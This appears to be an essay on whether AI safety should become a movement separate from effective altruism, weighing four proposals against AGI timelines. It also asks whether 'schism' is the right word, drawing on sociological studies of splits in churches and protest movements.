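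CEA also absorbed EA Funds, the parent of the Infrastructure Fund, in July 2025. The merger made CEA responsible for grants for animals, global health, the long-term future and the community. The Animal Welfare Fund, which had a full-time head, raised $9.9 million that year, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. The other funds were only kept running until CEA found people to lead them. They included the Infrastructure Fund, which had switched to principles-first grants in the hope of reviving the broad community.

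Coefficient Giving has kept several causes within one organisation by giving them separate teams and budgets. In January 2026 it had staff working on farm animal welfare and on economic abundance and growth (*EA organization updates January 2026*, 2026). It has since greatly increased its support for GiveWell's charities. Zabel's work on short timelines adds a specialist line of grants for projects that can produce results within months, while GiveWell is buying mosquito nets for the Congo for 2027 to 2029.

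## Should AI safety be a separate movement?

A student who worries about AI can now find a course, a job and friends in AI safety without hearing of effective altruism. That was much harder in 2016, when most organisations in the field had ties to the movement. Effective altruists disagree about what should happen next. Some want the two movements to separate on friendly terms. Some would let effective altruism end because they think it has done its work, and others want it to return to working on poverty and animal welfare. MacAskill, who first proposed the friendly separation, now thinks effective altruists should take on a much wider set of questions about AI.

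### Growing apart on good terms

In the 2023 comment where he described feeling pressure to hold particular beliefs, MacAskill also proposed that AI safety should have its own movement, as the older causes did. He wrote that AI safety was "more homegrown" than those causes, but that it was now big and getting enough attention to be separate. He worried that it would end up "eating EA". He thought effective altruism was supposed to be about the question of how to do the most good, and feared it was becoming about only one answer to that question.

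He also wanted significantly more resources for AI safety. He thought a broad movement would still be valuable if AI progress slowed, if AI risk became too popular to be neglected, or if the case for working on it proved wrong in important ways. Even someone who puts AI first can accept those reasons as a hedge against being wrong.

In September 2023 Barnes developed the idea in a forum post he called "rough speculation". He wanted AI safety to grow among people who work on AI and machine learning, and effective altruism to grow in other causes and as a movement for its own general ideas. Effective altruists would then be a minority in AI safety, as they already are in global health, and either field would continue if they left.

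The philosopher Michael Plant, replying to Barnes, compared effective altruism to a university, where people come to learn what they could do and many leave once they know. The university still matters because new students keep arriving and a few people have to stay to think about the options and explain them. Plant expected AI safety to form its own network in time, so people who cared about it would no longer need to take part in effective altruism.

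The comparison to a university leaves out funding. If AI safety became a separate movement and its funders followed, the Centre for Effective Altruism could lose what was its main source of money in 2024, and the groups that introduce newcomers to every cause might suffer. A friendly separation therefore depends on finding donors who will fund the general movement for its own sake.

Several readers thought AI safety would benefit from more distance from effective altruism. David Nash had met someone at EA Global in London who didn't know that people discussed AI safety there until someone suggested going. He suspected that many others interested in the subject would have got involved earlier if they had seen it under its own name. Another forum user wanted safety techniques to be popular and uncontroversial so that companies would adopt them widely, and feared people would dismiss them as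 a strange idea from effective altruists and rationalists.

David Manheim, who commented on the same proposal, said that many of the AI safety people he knew did not accept cause neutrality and were simply afraid of a near-term threat to everyone's survival. He was happy to have them, just as he was happy that global health agencies worked on pandemics, but he did not think this settled whether AI safety was a priority for effective altruists. He also thought the field was ceasing to be neglected. Six months earlier he would have guessed that it had high hundreds of people, but governments had since taken an interest, and he guessed that Britain's AI taskforce and related groups alone had hired a hundred.

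The main objection to separation came from people who had put AI first by following effective altruism's own reasoning. One of them, replying to MacAskill, thought that pushing their work outside the movement would go against everything it stood for. This person also thought it was backwards to protect effective altruism by spending its scarce community-building money on a second movement. They wanted effective altruism to teach its general method well and take credit for having noticed AI risk early.

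Separate conferences could also make each group's thinking worse. Agreement among AI safety workers would be even weaker evidence than it is now if they rarely met anyone who had considered the arguments and chosen to work on malaria instead. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller wanted more overlap between the groups. He argued that discussions of AI safety usually ask how to align AI with human interests and neglect some 70,000 other species of vertebrates. People who have worked on animal welfare are well placed to point this out at shared conferences.

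Some causes would also not clearly belong to either movement after a separation. Another reader asked where work on volcanoes, nuclear war and pandemics fit in the scheme. Barnes had left such causes out of his diagrams for simplicity, but anyone dividing a real conference would have to decide where to put them.

AI safety could leave effective altruism and become an ordinary profession rather than a separate movement. One forum user thought a profession would be less prone to groupthink, and pointed out that most global health work happens in agencies, hospitals and universities. But AI safety has relied on a community partly because organisations trying to prevent an AI catastrophe often need people who will work out for themselves what their job should be. A malaria charity, by contrast, can pay people who have never heard of effective altruism to hand out nets, because everyone knows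 what the job is.

### Letting effective altruism fade

Some people would go further and stop investing in effective altruism. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in February 2026, MacAskill described this view, which he rejects. Since GPT-4, AI systems have been able to do tasks that look like steps towards automating AI research, sooner than most people expected. Over the same period, the collapse of FTX badly damaged effective altruism's reputation. Someone might conclude from both that effective altruism is a "legacy project" and that everyone should get on with AI safety.

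One organiser's experience of recruiting students offers some support for this. The organiser, who wrote *AI safety field building vs EA CB* (CB is short for community-building), had run an effective altruism group at Stanford and then helped set up AI safety groups around Boston. They came to think that, for people able to do either well, building the AI safety field generally did more good than building the effective altruism community.

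In 2026 Matt Reardon, a former careers adviser at 80,000 Hours, started a project to revive local effective altruism communities. A reader of his announcement asked why people who work on other causes should still take part if effective altruists have found that AI safety does the most good. The reader still wanted to use evidence to do a lot of good, but their work had nothing to do with AI and the community no longer helped them with it.

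People who decide to work on AI safety, though, still have to decide what work to do. Koehler (2025), in *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well*, argued that nobody yet has a method that would reliably work if given more money and staff. She compared the effort to a start-up testing different products rather than a factory making one. The effort needs people who can change course and reason openly about right and wrong, because advanced AI will raise moral questions on which common sense has never been tested, such as whether an AI system should have rights if granting them would make people worse off.

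Koehler thought effective altruism encouraged both habits, though imperfectly. In her view, the professional AI safety community was more concerned with concrete action than with reconsidering its aims, and tended to present its proposals as common sense. She thought rationalists rethink things readily but care more about reasoning well than about doing good. She saw a case for a new moral movement devoted to AI, but expected it to take a long time and probably fail. A colleague who read her draft argued that people once had to be odd to see that AI mattered, but can now read about it anywhere. The colleague expected unusual moral thinking to be needed again soon, when society has to choose between very different futures with AI.

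Her readers disputed how much good this mindset does in practice. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, called effective altruist AI safety "a talent program for Anthropic". Koehler had praised a community whose methods are always open to renegotiation, but Elmore thought support for Anthropic was the one thing nobody would renegotiate. Ben West replied that in his experience effective altruists made up less than a quarter of the trust and safety teams at leading AI companies, but more than 80 per cent of the people on the least glamorous safety projects he had worked on. Elmore did not dispute his experience, but she worried that jobs at the companies attract the most talented people whatever else is available.

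Caleb Parikh, formerly of EA Funds, claimed that almost everyone he considered a top contributor to making AI go well had values typical of effective altruists, though he admitted that he knew a lot of effective altruists. Another reader thought this was circular. If "top contributor" means someone at a small institute devoted to preventing an AI catastrophe, most top contributors will share the outlook of the movement that steers people into those institutes. The people building AI have the most influence over it, and most of them are not effective altruists.

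So the evidence that effective altruists are unusually good at this work is mostly their own opinion of one another. Koehler's argument about the work itself is stronger. The work includes cause prioritisation, because somebody has to decide which AI problems matter most.

MacAskill doesn't mind if the name "effective altruism" disappears. He told 80,000 Hours that he supports votes for women without calling himself a suffragette, and that the best outcome would be for the idea of effective altruism to seem quaint. But the term "suffragette" became obsolete after women had won the vote, whereas few people yet choose their careers or donations by comparing causes. If effective altruism faded now, that practice might well fade too.

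### Going back to the older causes

Other critics want AI safety to leave effective altruism, or at least to stop dominating it, so that the movement can be what they remember. Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023) urged the movement to "rediscover humanism". *The sad decline of effective altruism* recalls a time when the movement rested on Peter Singer's philosophy and GiveWell's research, and its ideas were only somewhat radical because they extended what most people already did. The movement asked people who gave a little to charity to give a tenth of their income, and people who cared about cats and dogs to care about chickens too.

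A movement like that would be easier to explain and its results easier to check. It would also be growing. MacAskill reported that effective giving, or donating to charities chosen for their cost-effectiveness, grew by about 10 per cent a year even through the FTX crisis. It then rose by roughly 40 to 50 per cent in a year, to about $1.8 billion, according to *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026). New Giving What We Can pledges fell from 1,600 in 2022 to 600 in 2023, but growth has since recovered, and more than 10,000 people have now taken the pledge.

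One reader told Reardon that funding for projects outside AI had "dried up". Another replied that Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, had moved $25 million in 2022 and $140 million in 2024, and that a careers site had listed 148 jobs in four days, only ten of them explicitly in AI safety. The first reader conceded the point about the large organisations but still found far fewer fellowships and small grants to apply for than five years earlier. Both could be right, because a charity can get much richer without offering first grants to young researchers.

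This growth is good news for the older causes, but it happened while AI safety was growing too, so it doesn't show that AI safety has to leave for them to thrive. The period the movement would be returning to is also unclear, because about a third of members in MacAskill's small 2012 survey already planned to donate to reducing existential risk.

A movement that excluded AI in advance would be a movement for global health and animal welfare, and would no longer be asking how to do the most good. There is nothing wrong with that, and many of its supporters might prefer it, but they would have to defend their decision to stop asking that question.

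A better argument for the older causes accepts that AI could be dangerous. One forum user suggested that AI safety comes first only for someone whose estimate of the risk falls within a certain range. If the risk is tiny, other problems are bigger. If catastrophe is nearly certain, AI safety work can hardly change anything, and it makes more sense to help people and animals while there is time. Invented numbers show how this might work:

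| Chance of catastrophe | Share of the risk that the work removes | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 100 | 0.001 |
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 0.1 |
| 99% | 1 in 100,000 | about 0.001 |

The forum user thought the range was fairly wide, but not wide enough to justify abandoning every other cause.

### MacAskill's third way

In October 2025, MacAskill proposed a third way, in which effective altruism would make the transition to AGI a major focus and add causes beyond AI safety while keeping its older ones.

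The new causes address problems that would remain even if researchers solved the alignment problem, so that an AI did exactly what its owner wanted. The owner could use it to seize control of a country. Citizens might come to rely on AI advisers that quietly shape their politics. And if AI systems turn out to have experiences that matter, people could be mistreating them in enormous numbers.

Few people work on these problems. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, almost nobody takes AI rights and welfare seriously yet, though MacAskill expects them to be mainstream concerns within five years. He also wants more work on AI character, the personality and dispositions that companies give their models. A model's character could matter a great deal if a user asked it for help during a constitutional crisis. Google DeepMind reportedly has no team working on AI character.

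MacAskill thinks effective altruists are suited to such work because they are used to considering strange ideas without getting too attached to them. Some safety researchers who read a draft told him he had been too modest, and that people who think about the whole problem, including the possibility of an AI that can recognise any test, contribute more than those who treat safety as a job.

In 2023 MacAskill wanted effective altruism to have more space from AI, and two years later he wanted AI to have a larger place in it. The biggest change was in how much attention he wanted the rest of the movement to give to AI. He had already listed digital minds and the ownership of AI among his priorities in June 2023, and in both years he wanted a movement that compared many problems, kept its older causes and did not treat AI safety as the only answer. The two proposals are also compatible, since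 AI safety could have its own movement while effective altruists take up the questions it neglects.

He also complained that a "principles-first" approach can end up protecting old causes. A student group might split its meetings equally between poverty, animals and existential risk because that was the balance in 2018. That group is treating an old conclusion as a principle, even if it thinks it is being neutral. If AI welfare now looks more neglected than anything on the programme, the reasoning that once led the group to include malaria nets should lead it to include AI welfare too.

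The plan could still bring about what MacAskill feared in 2023. A malaria researcher who goes to a conference and finds sessions on AI welfare, AI character, AI persuasion, AI-assisted coups and alignment may feel that AI has taken over the programme, even though only one session is about alignment.

Events are also difficult to design for people with such different expectations. One of Reardon's readers said that half the potential audience thinks AI is clearly the biggest thing happening and the other half thinks it is clearly overhyped. An organiser can hold one good debate between them, but once the course moves on to details, half the students lose interest. Reardon answered that people should come to effective altruism to form a view of the world, and that a group that only served views they already held would miss the point.

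The reader who worked outside AI doubted that such a movement could last, because its members would have to trust the method more than any conclusion while also treating the importance of AI as settled. The reader's example was Forethought, the research organisation where MacAskill works. Its predecessor paid doctoral students from many fields to study how to do the most good and brought them together in Oxford for a month. Forethought now studies the arrival of superintelligent AI, mostly with its own staff. It may be doing more valuable research than before, but it no longer brings in many of the people most likely to tell it that it has chosen the wrong subject.

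Rob Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours interview, raised a different problem. He asked why someone with the ordinary motive of stopping AI from killing their children should tie their project to FTX and a charity for shrimp. MacAskill replied that he was defending a way of thinking and did not care what people called themselves. That answers the objection for individuals, but a movement still needs a name for its conferences and student groups, and the name "effective altruism" is associated with causes like shrimp welfare.

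### Influence as a substitute for good outcomes

Reardon's earlier post *The Soul of EA is in Trouble*, published under the name Mjreard, described what might go wrong if AI safety dropped its founding questions. In this scenario, people start a policy institute to prevent a catastrophe. To win allies, they stop talking about extinction and write about questions that officials already care about. They plan to use their influence for the original purpose later, but by then they may have spent years being rewarded for something else, like a politician who compromises to get elected and never stops compromising.

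A reader described three ways this could happen. An institute might keep its aim but always find a reason to gain more influence before pursuing it. Its aim might change as it hired people who did not share it. Or its staff, who like most people want the respect of those around them, might move from friends who admired careful work on extinction to colleagues who admire press coverage. The reader guessed that the third was the most common.

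The second can happen without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that 18 of an institute's 20 staff joined because they feared extinction. Each year four of the worried staff leave, and only one of their four replacements shares the fear. After three years the worried staff are a minority of nine out of 20.

Evidence of such drift is thin. Mjreard criticised BlueDot's widely used AI safety course, whose most digestible reading on risks covered discrimination, copyright and faulty self-driving cars before anything catastrophic. More than once, Mjreard had met people who had finished the course and seemed unaware that anyone worried about extinction. These are only a few conversations, and the course might still have led other students to the subject. A fairer test would be to compare the share of published work that addresses catastrophic risks now and five years ago at institutes that effective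 altruists founded.

Supporters of a separate movement reply that broad coalitions need neutral language. A law on AI needs votes from politicians who have no interest in moral philosophy, and an engineer can make a model harder to steal without having any opinion about future generations. An institute that required agreement on philosophy would turn away most of the people it needs. Reardon accepts much of this. He calls a professional, neutral AI safety field "an emphatically worthwhile experiment", but complains that after FTX collapsed, it became almost the only approach anyone was trying.

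Neutral language works well when people with different motives want the same thing. Someone who fears for her children and someone who cares about the next million years can both support testing a model before release. They may disagree about whether to delay a technology that could cure people alive today, or whether to grant rights to machines. So a coalition can set aside the founding questions in much of its daily work, provided some of its leaders keep asking them. Reardon suggests doing this by regularly thinking about what happens on a factory farm and explaining why one's own project matters more. A researcher who is preventing extinction can easily explain this, but someone whose work slightly reduces companies' paperwork may have to reconsider the project.

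### If AGI comes late, and if it comes soon

Each proposal is partly a bet on timing.

| Proposal | If AGI is decades away | If AGI is a few years away |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly separation | Gains time for both movements to build their own institutions. Loses regular argument between people in different causes. | Gains recruits who dislike effective altruism. Loses scarce staff time to building a second set of groups and conferences. |
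| Letting effective altruism fade | Gains some extra AI safety workers. Loses the community that could have moved to other problems. | Gains people and money for urgent work. Loses people trained to ask whether that work is the right work. |
| Returning to older causes | Gains steady benefits for people and animals. Loses a part in decades of preparation for AI. | Gains quick relief for people and animals alive now. Loses influence over AI when it matters most. |
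| MacAskill's third way | Gains an early start on neglected questions. Loses effort spent on AI systems that may turn out quite different, and attention for older causes. | Gains people ready to advise on rights and power before the rules are fixed. Loses some people who might have worked on alignment. |

Friendly separation is especially sensitive to timing. If a new AI safety network takes three years to become as useful as the shared one, its members get one year of full use from it if the crucial decisions are four years away, and 17 if they are 20 years away. Separating made more sense in 2023 than it would today for someone who expects AGI by 2030, although that person could still use the AI safety groups that now exist.

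Letting effective altruism fade is the hardest choice to undo. A conference can add or drop AI sessions every year, and a group focused on malaria can invite an AI researcher to speak next month. But another of Reardon's readers doubted that anyone could rebuild a community after its members had grown older and moved on, because a community depends on who happened to meet and when. Reardon believes, from his impression of his friends, that if the prospect of transformative AI disappeared, the best effective altruists would open their books on animal welfare the next day. Even if he is right, they would need colleagues who had kept working on animals in the meantime.

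## Is "schism" the right word?

Most people who want AI safety to leave effective altruism hope everyone will stay on good terms. "Schism" suggests something angrier, such as a church splitting in two, with each half claiming to be the real one. Phib used the word in the title of a 2023 post, *EA and AI Safety Schism*, but seems to have meant something milder. One of Phib's examples was a chat with a co-worker, who remarked how weird it would be for children born now to live entirely online. Phib thought that could be the least of it, "if we're alive". They expected very different futures but did not quarrel. Phib also described the schism as "a personal cognitive dissonance", so it was partly a conflict among Phib's own beliefs.

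The comments contain two objections to the word "schism". One is that people who rank causes differently merely have different world models, meaning different factual beliefs about how the world works and will change, and that this isn't enough to call a schism. The commenter who said this also warned that the label might come true. The other objection is that the word carries "false connotations of conflict". Phib accepted the criticism. The exchange is only three short comments, so it doesn't show what effective altruists in general think of the word.

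The objection about world models is the weaker of the two. People can fall out over facts as bitterly as over values, and this disagreement is about both. Amara and Ben gave AI the same 10 per cent chance of wiping out humanity but still chose different causes, because they disagreed about how much weight to give future people, hens and long shots. The objection about conflict is stronger because anyone can check it by looking for signs of a fight.

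### What makes a split a schism

Sociologists who study protest movements have separate words for kinds of conflict that are easy to confuse. In *Conflict and Factionalism in Peace Movements*, Kretschmer uses "infighting" for disagreements among activists in the same movement and "factionalism" for more serious and organised rivalry. A schism is a formal break, as when some members leave because they cannot resolve the conflict.

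Infighting often stops well short of a schism. Ghaziani and Kretschmer (2019) argue in *Infighting and Insurrection* that it can even help a group work out what it stands for. They contrast it with two schisms in the early years of the National Organization for Women (NOW), an American feminist group. Conservative members from Ohio walked out of a conference when NOW decided to support abortion rights, and later founded the Women's Equity Action League. Many members with ties to trade unions left when NOW backed the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have overturned laws protecting women at work.

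The sociologist Deborah Balser compared four American organisations: Students for a Democratic Society, the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, the environmental group Earth First! and the American Federation of Labor. She looked for the causes of splits rather than treating them as the natural end of an argument. She found that outside pressure could help cause them, through changes in political opportunities, government repression, competition for money and attention, or relations with other organisations.

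Something like this happened to Rainbow Movement, a Czech environmental group, in the 1990s. The government put environmentalists on a list of subversives, and they lost funding. Their disagreements grew worse until some members left to found a group called Nesehnutí. Effective altruists have also had shocks since 2022, with the collapse of FTX and the boom in AI.

In *Explaining Schism in American Protestant Denominations, 1890–1990*, Sutton and Chaves (2004) define a church schism as the formation of a new national organisation that wins the loyalty and resources of some of the old one's congregations. They argue that schism usually follows an attempt by leaders to tighten their control. Northern and southern Methodists had disagreed about slavery since 1784 and lived with a compromise from 1816, but their church split only after its General Conference tried in 1844 to remove a southern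 bishop who had become a slaveholder through inheritance and marriage.

A looser definition would make schisms very common. *From Fault Line to Group Fission* (2006) uses the neutral term "fission" whenever two or more members leave together to start or join another group. By that standard, it would be a fission if two students left a university's effective altruism group together to found an AI safety society.

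Psychologists have studied why people want to break away from a group. In *Contested identities and schisms in groups*, Sani and Reicher (2000) analysed a video and a booklet made for a rally against women priests in the Church of England. The opponents believed that ordaining women changed the essence of the Church. Their choice between resisting from inside and leaving depended on whether they expected to have a chance to press their case there.

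*Should we stay or should we go?* (2002) tested a fuller version of this idea on 211 Church officials who opposed women priests. In the model, people believe that a change has subverted the group's identity. They then feel that they cannot voice dissent and that the group is no longer a single body, and these feelings make them want to leave. The officials' answers fitted the model, although people who want to leave may not do so.

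Together these studies suggest five things to look for:

| Criterion | What would meet it |
|---|---|
| Lasting groups | The same people stay on the same side for years, and few belong to both sides |
| Separate institutions | A new organisation wins members and money away from an old one |
| Incompatible claims to the shared identity | Each side says that it is the true heir and that the other has abandoned the tradition |
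| Hostility | People treat the other side as opponents, not as colleagues with a different job |
| Loss of a voice | One side believes it can no longer influence the whole |

Loss of a voice is a warning sign more than a part of the definition, since people can feel ignored for years without leaving.

### AI safety and the other causes

Support for AI safety and support for global health overlap. In 2024 at least about 40 per cent of survey respondents rated both causes highly, so a split between the causes would not divide the membership neatly in two. People who work full-time on AI safety are a more distinct group. Mjreard described a "tidal wave" of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. But people leaving one at a time do not make a schism, because in a schism the leavers act together. It is also unclear how many have left.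 The study that questioned the same 184 people twice ended in 2017, and its published results covered their priorities, not what they called themselves.

AI safety has its own student groups, courses and employers, but few of them would pass Sutton and Chaves's test for a schism, which requires a new organisation to take over part of an old one's following and income. The nearest case is 80,000 Hours, which shifted its staff and website towards AI but still describes itself as part of the effective altruism "ecosystem". Funding has not split either. Coefficient Giving pays for both malaria nets and AI safety, whereas the two sides of a church schism would each have to find their own income.

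Rationalists and effective altruists now hold some events separately. In June 2024 JWS, in *JWS's Quick takes*, found it odd that LessOnline, a conference for rationalists, was held at exactly the same time as an EA Global. It added to JWS's impression that people in the San Francisco Bay Area were not very interested in what other effective altruists had to say. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that the clash was "90% coincidence", because two other events had largely fixed the date. He added that he would have felt sadder about it if he had been more interested in investing in effective altruism, though this probably would not have changed the decision. His answer suggests waning interest in effective altruism rather than a wish to compete with it.

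One side claims the shared identity more than the other. MacAskill wrote in 2025 that, among people heavily involved in AI safety, he often met the view that effective altruism had done its job. He gave the example of Constellation, a Berkeley office where many of them work. People who think the movement is finished have no reason to claim to be its true heirs, whereas both sides in the Church of England wanted to be the Church.

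Some supporters of the older causes believe that AI has changed the essence of effective altruism, much as opponents of women priests believed that ordaining women changed the essence of their Church. The usual reply is that effective altruism is the question of how to do the most good, and a new answer doesn't change the question. This should satisfy people who joined for the method, as most members say they did, but it will not satisfy someone who joined to fight poverty and never had much interest in comparing causes.

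The argument over 80,000 Hours came closer to a dispute between two sides claiming the same tradition, because Koehler and her critics both appealed to neutrality between causes. But the critics were mostly sad about the decision, and several praised the new work.

Evidence about hostility is the most limited. The surveys cover how satisfied people are with the community and why some have lost interest, and disagreement over causes is a common complaint. But a person can be dissatisfied with the movement's priorities and still like the people who chose them. It would be better to ask whether a malaria researcher would be happy to share an office with an AI safety researcher, and whether each thinks the other's work is worth funding.

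There are more signs that one side is losing its voice. The Infrastructure Fund's 2023 plan left community groups for global health with no obvious place to apply, and 80,000 Hours narrowed its service without notice. Nobody represented animal welfare in the working group on recruitment, and some people in global health wondered whether effective altruism conferences were still for them. However, anyone can publish an objection on the forum, and senior staff often answer. Supporters of global health also have a funder that has committed $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations this year, a kind of influence that the opponents of women priests lacked.

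"Voice" is difficult to define in a movement without elections. The Church of England has a General Synod that votes, so a losing side knows when it has lost. Effective altruism has no assembly, and whoever runs or funds an organisation makes most of the decisions. Readers of *EA is too New & Important to Schism*, a forum post from 2023, disagreed about whether this left anyone powerless. One reader did not see what central power was coercing people, since the worst CEA could do was ban them from its conferences. The same reader suggested that anyone who wanted democratic control of grants start a small fund that worked that way. An organiser answered that local organisers were overstretched, insecurely paid and could not build such things on their own.

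The lack of a strong centre may make a schism less likely. Sutton and Chaves found that schisms in churches were closely connected to mergers and other attempts at consolidation. CEA's absorption of EA Funds in 2025 was a consolidation of a sort, but it did not require local groups to take a position on AI. Effective altruism also has no equivalent of the Methodists' General Conference, which tried to remove a bishop, so nobody can expel a donor from the movement for buying bed nets.

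### A warning from New Atheism

*EA is too New & Important to Schism* was a response to scandals, including the collapse of FTX, and to the bitter arguments that followed about how members should treat each other. Members were not divided over AI. The post urged people to reconcile, on the grounds that successful movements usually avoid schisms when they are young. According to the post, Christianity had no major schism until the Council of Nicaea in 325, after centuries of gaining followers.

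Its modern example was New Atheism, a movement of outspoken critics of religion that attracted many of the same kinds of people as effective altruism. According to the post, some prominent members tried to split off a branch committed to social justice, Atheism Plus, just as the public was beginning to notice the movement. The attempt damaged the movement's unity and helped make it irrelevant.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. The public had noticed New Atheism long before Atheism Plus began in 2012, since Richard Dawkins's *The God Delusion* was a bestseller in 2006. A fading movement may also argue more, or its arguments may become easier to see. Kretschmer makes the second point about the British anti-nuclear movement, whose members had disagreed from the beginning but attracted attention for it only once the movement was in decline. Early schisms are also not always fatal. One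 reader pointed out that Islam divided into Sunni and Shia very early and still became the world's second-largest religion.

New Atheism also divided over politics and conduct, and supporters of Atheism Plus wanted to change what it meant to be a good member. Disagreeing about whether AI safety or malaria should get the next million dollars doesn't require that change. People who disagree about this can still admire each other, which is often not true of people arguing about sexism or racism. In 2023 other forum users thought that incompatible cultures might force effective altruists apart, and this seems more likely to cause a real schism than disagreement over cause prioritisation.

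One reader listed four ways in which a schism might start:

- Members hold irreconcilable beliefs and see every dollar for one cause as a loss to another.
- Members without formal power stop trusting the people who run the institutions.
- People lose faith that effective altruism can achieve its goals, or decide that the goals are wrong.
- A powerful new movement appeals to the same kinds of people.

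Phib's worry is closest to the fight over beliefs and resources, which the reader thought a commitment to pluralism could overcome. The reader considered a loss of trust in leaders by far the biggest threat. AI safety could also become the powerful new movement, although people can belong to both it and effective altruism.

Another reader explained how arguments about a movement's direction can feel twice as large as they are. The reader was thinking of rules of conduct, but the same thing can happen with money. Suppose Chloe wants AI to get 40 per cent of the movement's resources and believes it gets 20. Dan wants AI to get 20 per cent and believes it gets 40. When Chloe asks for 20 points more, Dan adds them to the 40 he believes AI already gets and thinks she wants 60. They seem to be 40 points apart, but the real gap is 20.

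Mistakes like these are easy to make in effective altruism. Someone who mostly goes to conferences sees far more focus on AI than someone who reads lists of grants. Chloe and Dan could resolve half of their disagreement by each naming the share they want AI to get instead of saying "more" or "less".

Another reader found "schism" "a pretty loaded word" and thought an amicable parting might leave everyone better off. The reader also suggested a kind of federalism, in which people with different outlooks could have separate conferences and networks while central organisations did somewhat less. The reader compared this to Christianity, which includes both Baptists and Catholics. The reader was thinking of cultural differences, but much of this has since happened with AI.

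### Two movements with one name

In June 2026 a critic on the forum argued that people use "effective altruism" for two different things. "EA 1.0" is the movement before 2013, which concentrated on global poverty. "EA 2.0" is the movement since 2017, which concentrates on AI, longtermism and existential risk. The critic thought the older version still existed inside the newer one and might have grown, but that its share of effective altruism had fallen from 100 per cent to perhaps half or less.

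Giving the two projects different names makes it harder to defend one by citing the strengths of the other. When critics complain that effective altruists have little good evidence that superintelligence is near, defenders often reply that GiveWell reads the scientific literature and relies on randomised trials. GiveWell's standards are high, but they are not evidence that a forecast about AI is any good.

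The distinction oversimplifies the history, since some effective altruists were already planning to donate to existential risk in 2012. The labels also don't fit people who rate both malaria and AI highly. A reader proposed replacing them with "global health" and "longtermism", which are more descriptive. The critic answered that many people worry about AI without being longtermists, and that accurate names would have to group global health with animal welfare and AI safety with longtermism. Those names cover four interests, which makes it harder to see two movements.

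The critic nevertheless sounds like a schismatic would. They support EA 1.0, oppose EA 2.0, accuse the forum of suppressing their side and want a separate place for EA 1.0 to talk. This meets most of the criteria, but the critic is only one person. Readers voted the post down, but many of the replies concerned a separate accusation, that a cult had infiltrated the movement in the 2010s. The low score therefore doesn't show what readers thought of the names EA 1.0 and EA 2.0.

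### Whether to build superintelligence at all

People who put AI first have a dispute of their own that looks more like a schism. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, has described two camps within AI safety. One thinks somebody will inevitably build superintelligence, and that it should be a careful company or country. The other thinks nobody should race to build it. Aguirre (2025) defends the second position in *Keep the Future Human*, arguing that humanity should "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence and build other kinds of AI instead.

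For a while both camps could sign the same documents. Tegmark's allies signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, and so did Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman, who run three of the leading AI companies. In 2025 Tegmark offered the heads of all the leading American AI companies a new statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, and none signed.

Someone who funds a careful AI company and someone who funds a campaign to stop all such companies are working against each other, whereas a donor who buys malaria nets does nothing to undo the work of an AI safety researcher. A reader of *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* thought that giving to a charity that turned into a commercial AI developer and giving to lobbyists for a pause might both have been mistakes, but found it implausible that both were good causes.

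The language is harsher too. A forum user who shared Tegmark's account in 2025 wrote that most of effective altruism's money, power and influence seemed to be "on the wrong side of history", and no longer really identified as an effective altruist. In the same quarrel, Elmore called effective altruist AI safety a talent programme for Anthropic. In another online exchange about AI safety, one participant described two groups that both cared about safety but were taking "active steps to eradicate the other party". Their opponent replied that the situation was not nearly so binary.

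Forum users have argued about who belongs to the movement. One thought it wrong to call Elmore a prominent member of the community, because many effective altruists treat campaigners for a pause as a fringe. Another replied that she had organised effective altruists at Harvard, written one of the forum's most influential posts and sincerely based her career decisions on the movement's principles. The campaigners have also divided among themselves, with some activists leaving PauseAI for a splinter group called Stop AI.

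So this dispute meets the criteria for hostility and incompatible claims better than the one Phib described. It does less well on lasting groups. When someone polled forum users about AI policy, the 39 people who voted spread themselves across the options:

| Preferred policy | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| Never build AGI | 13% |
| Pause AI now in some form | 26% |
| Pause if a particular event or threshold occurs | 21% |
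| Some other regulation | 31% |
| Neutral | 5% |
| Speed up AI in a safe American lab | 5% |

Of 39 voters, about 60 per cent wanted a pause now, later or for ever, and roughly two wanted to go faster. Tegmark's critic of the movement was unimpressed because no large donor and nobody from Open Philanthropy, CEA or 80,000 Hours had taken part. This complaint is about a gap between members and the people with money, the danger that the reader of the schism post feared most. But we can't tell how large the gap is from so few self-selected votes.

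Many people also hold positions between the camps. Tegmark's side would accept superintelligence if it could meet agreed safety standards, and someone at an AI company might want those standards too. One employee told Tegmark they would have signed the 2025 statement if not for the effect on their career. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) gives a similar warning about the argument that followed the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 call for a six-month pause. It describes a "nascent, identity-based conflict" between people worried about AI's present social harms and people worried about more powerful AI in future, though someone can easily worry about both.

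If the dispute over superintelligence ended in a schism, it would divide AI safety more than effective altruism. Both camps claim to be working for safety, and many of their members have never cared about effective altruism.

### Better words

"Disagreement" is the safest alternative, and it describes Phib and the co-worker well. But it is too weak for a change that has moved jobs, grants and conference programmes, because people can disagree for years without any of that happening.

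"Division of labour" may make the disagreement sound friendlier than it is. In a hospital, surgeons and nurses do different jobs as parts of one plan, and each wants the other's work done. Coefficient Giving's separate teams fit this description, since one organisation chose to fund them all. The movement as a whole fits it less well. When Rodriguez asked people working on other causes to apply for AI safety jobs before Christmas, she was asking them to leave their current work. A supporter of animal welfare who thinks money spent on AI safety is wasted does not accept the division either.

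"Specialisation" is a weaker term. It means that people or organisations concentrate on one thing, with or without others' approval. It is the right word for what 80,000 Hours did in 2025, and for a student group that becomes an AI safety group. The word applies whether or not the specialists still talk to each other.

"Drifting apart" fits the people who stopped calling themselves effective altruists without a quarrel. It also fits Habryka, who knew that LessOnline clashed with an EA Global and was not much troubled by it. Barnes leaned towards treating effective altruism and AI safety as distinct fields, which is where continued drift would lead. But the word "drift" can also hide decisions, such as closing the Infrastructure Fund to single-cause groups or choosing what 80,000 Hours would stop publishing. People who lost a service through those decisions can fairly object to calling them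 drift.

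## How calling it a split could affect the community

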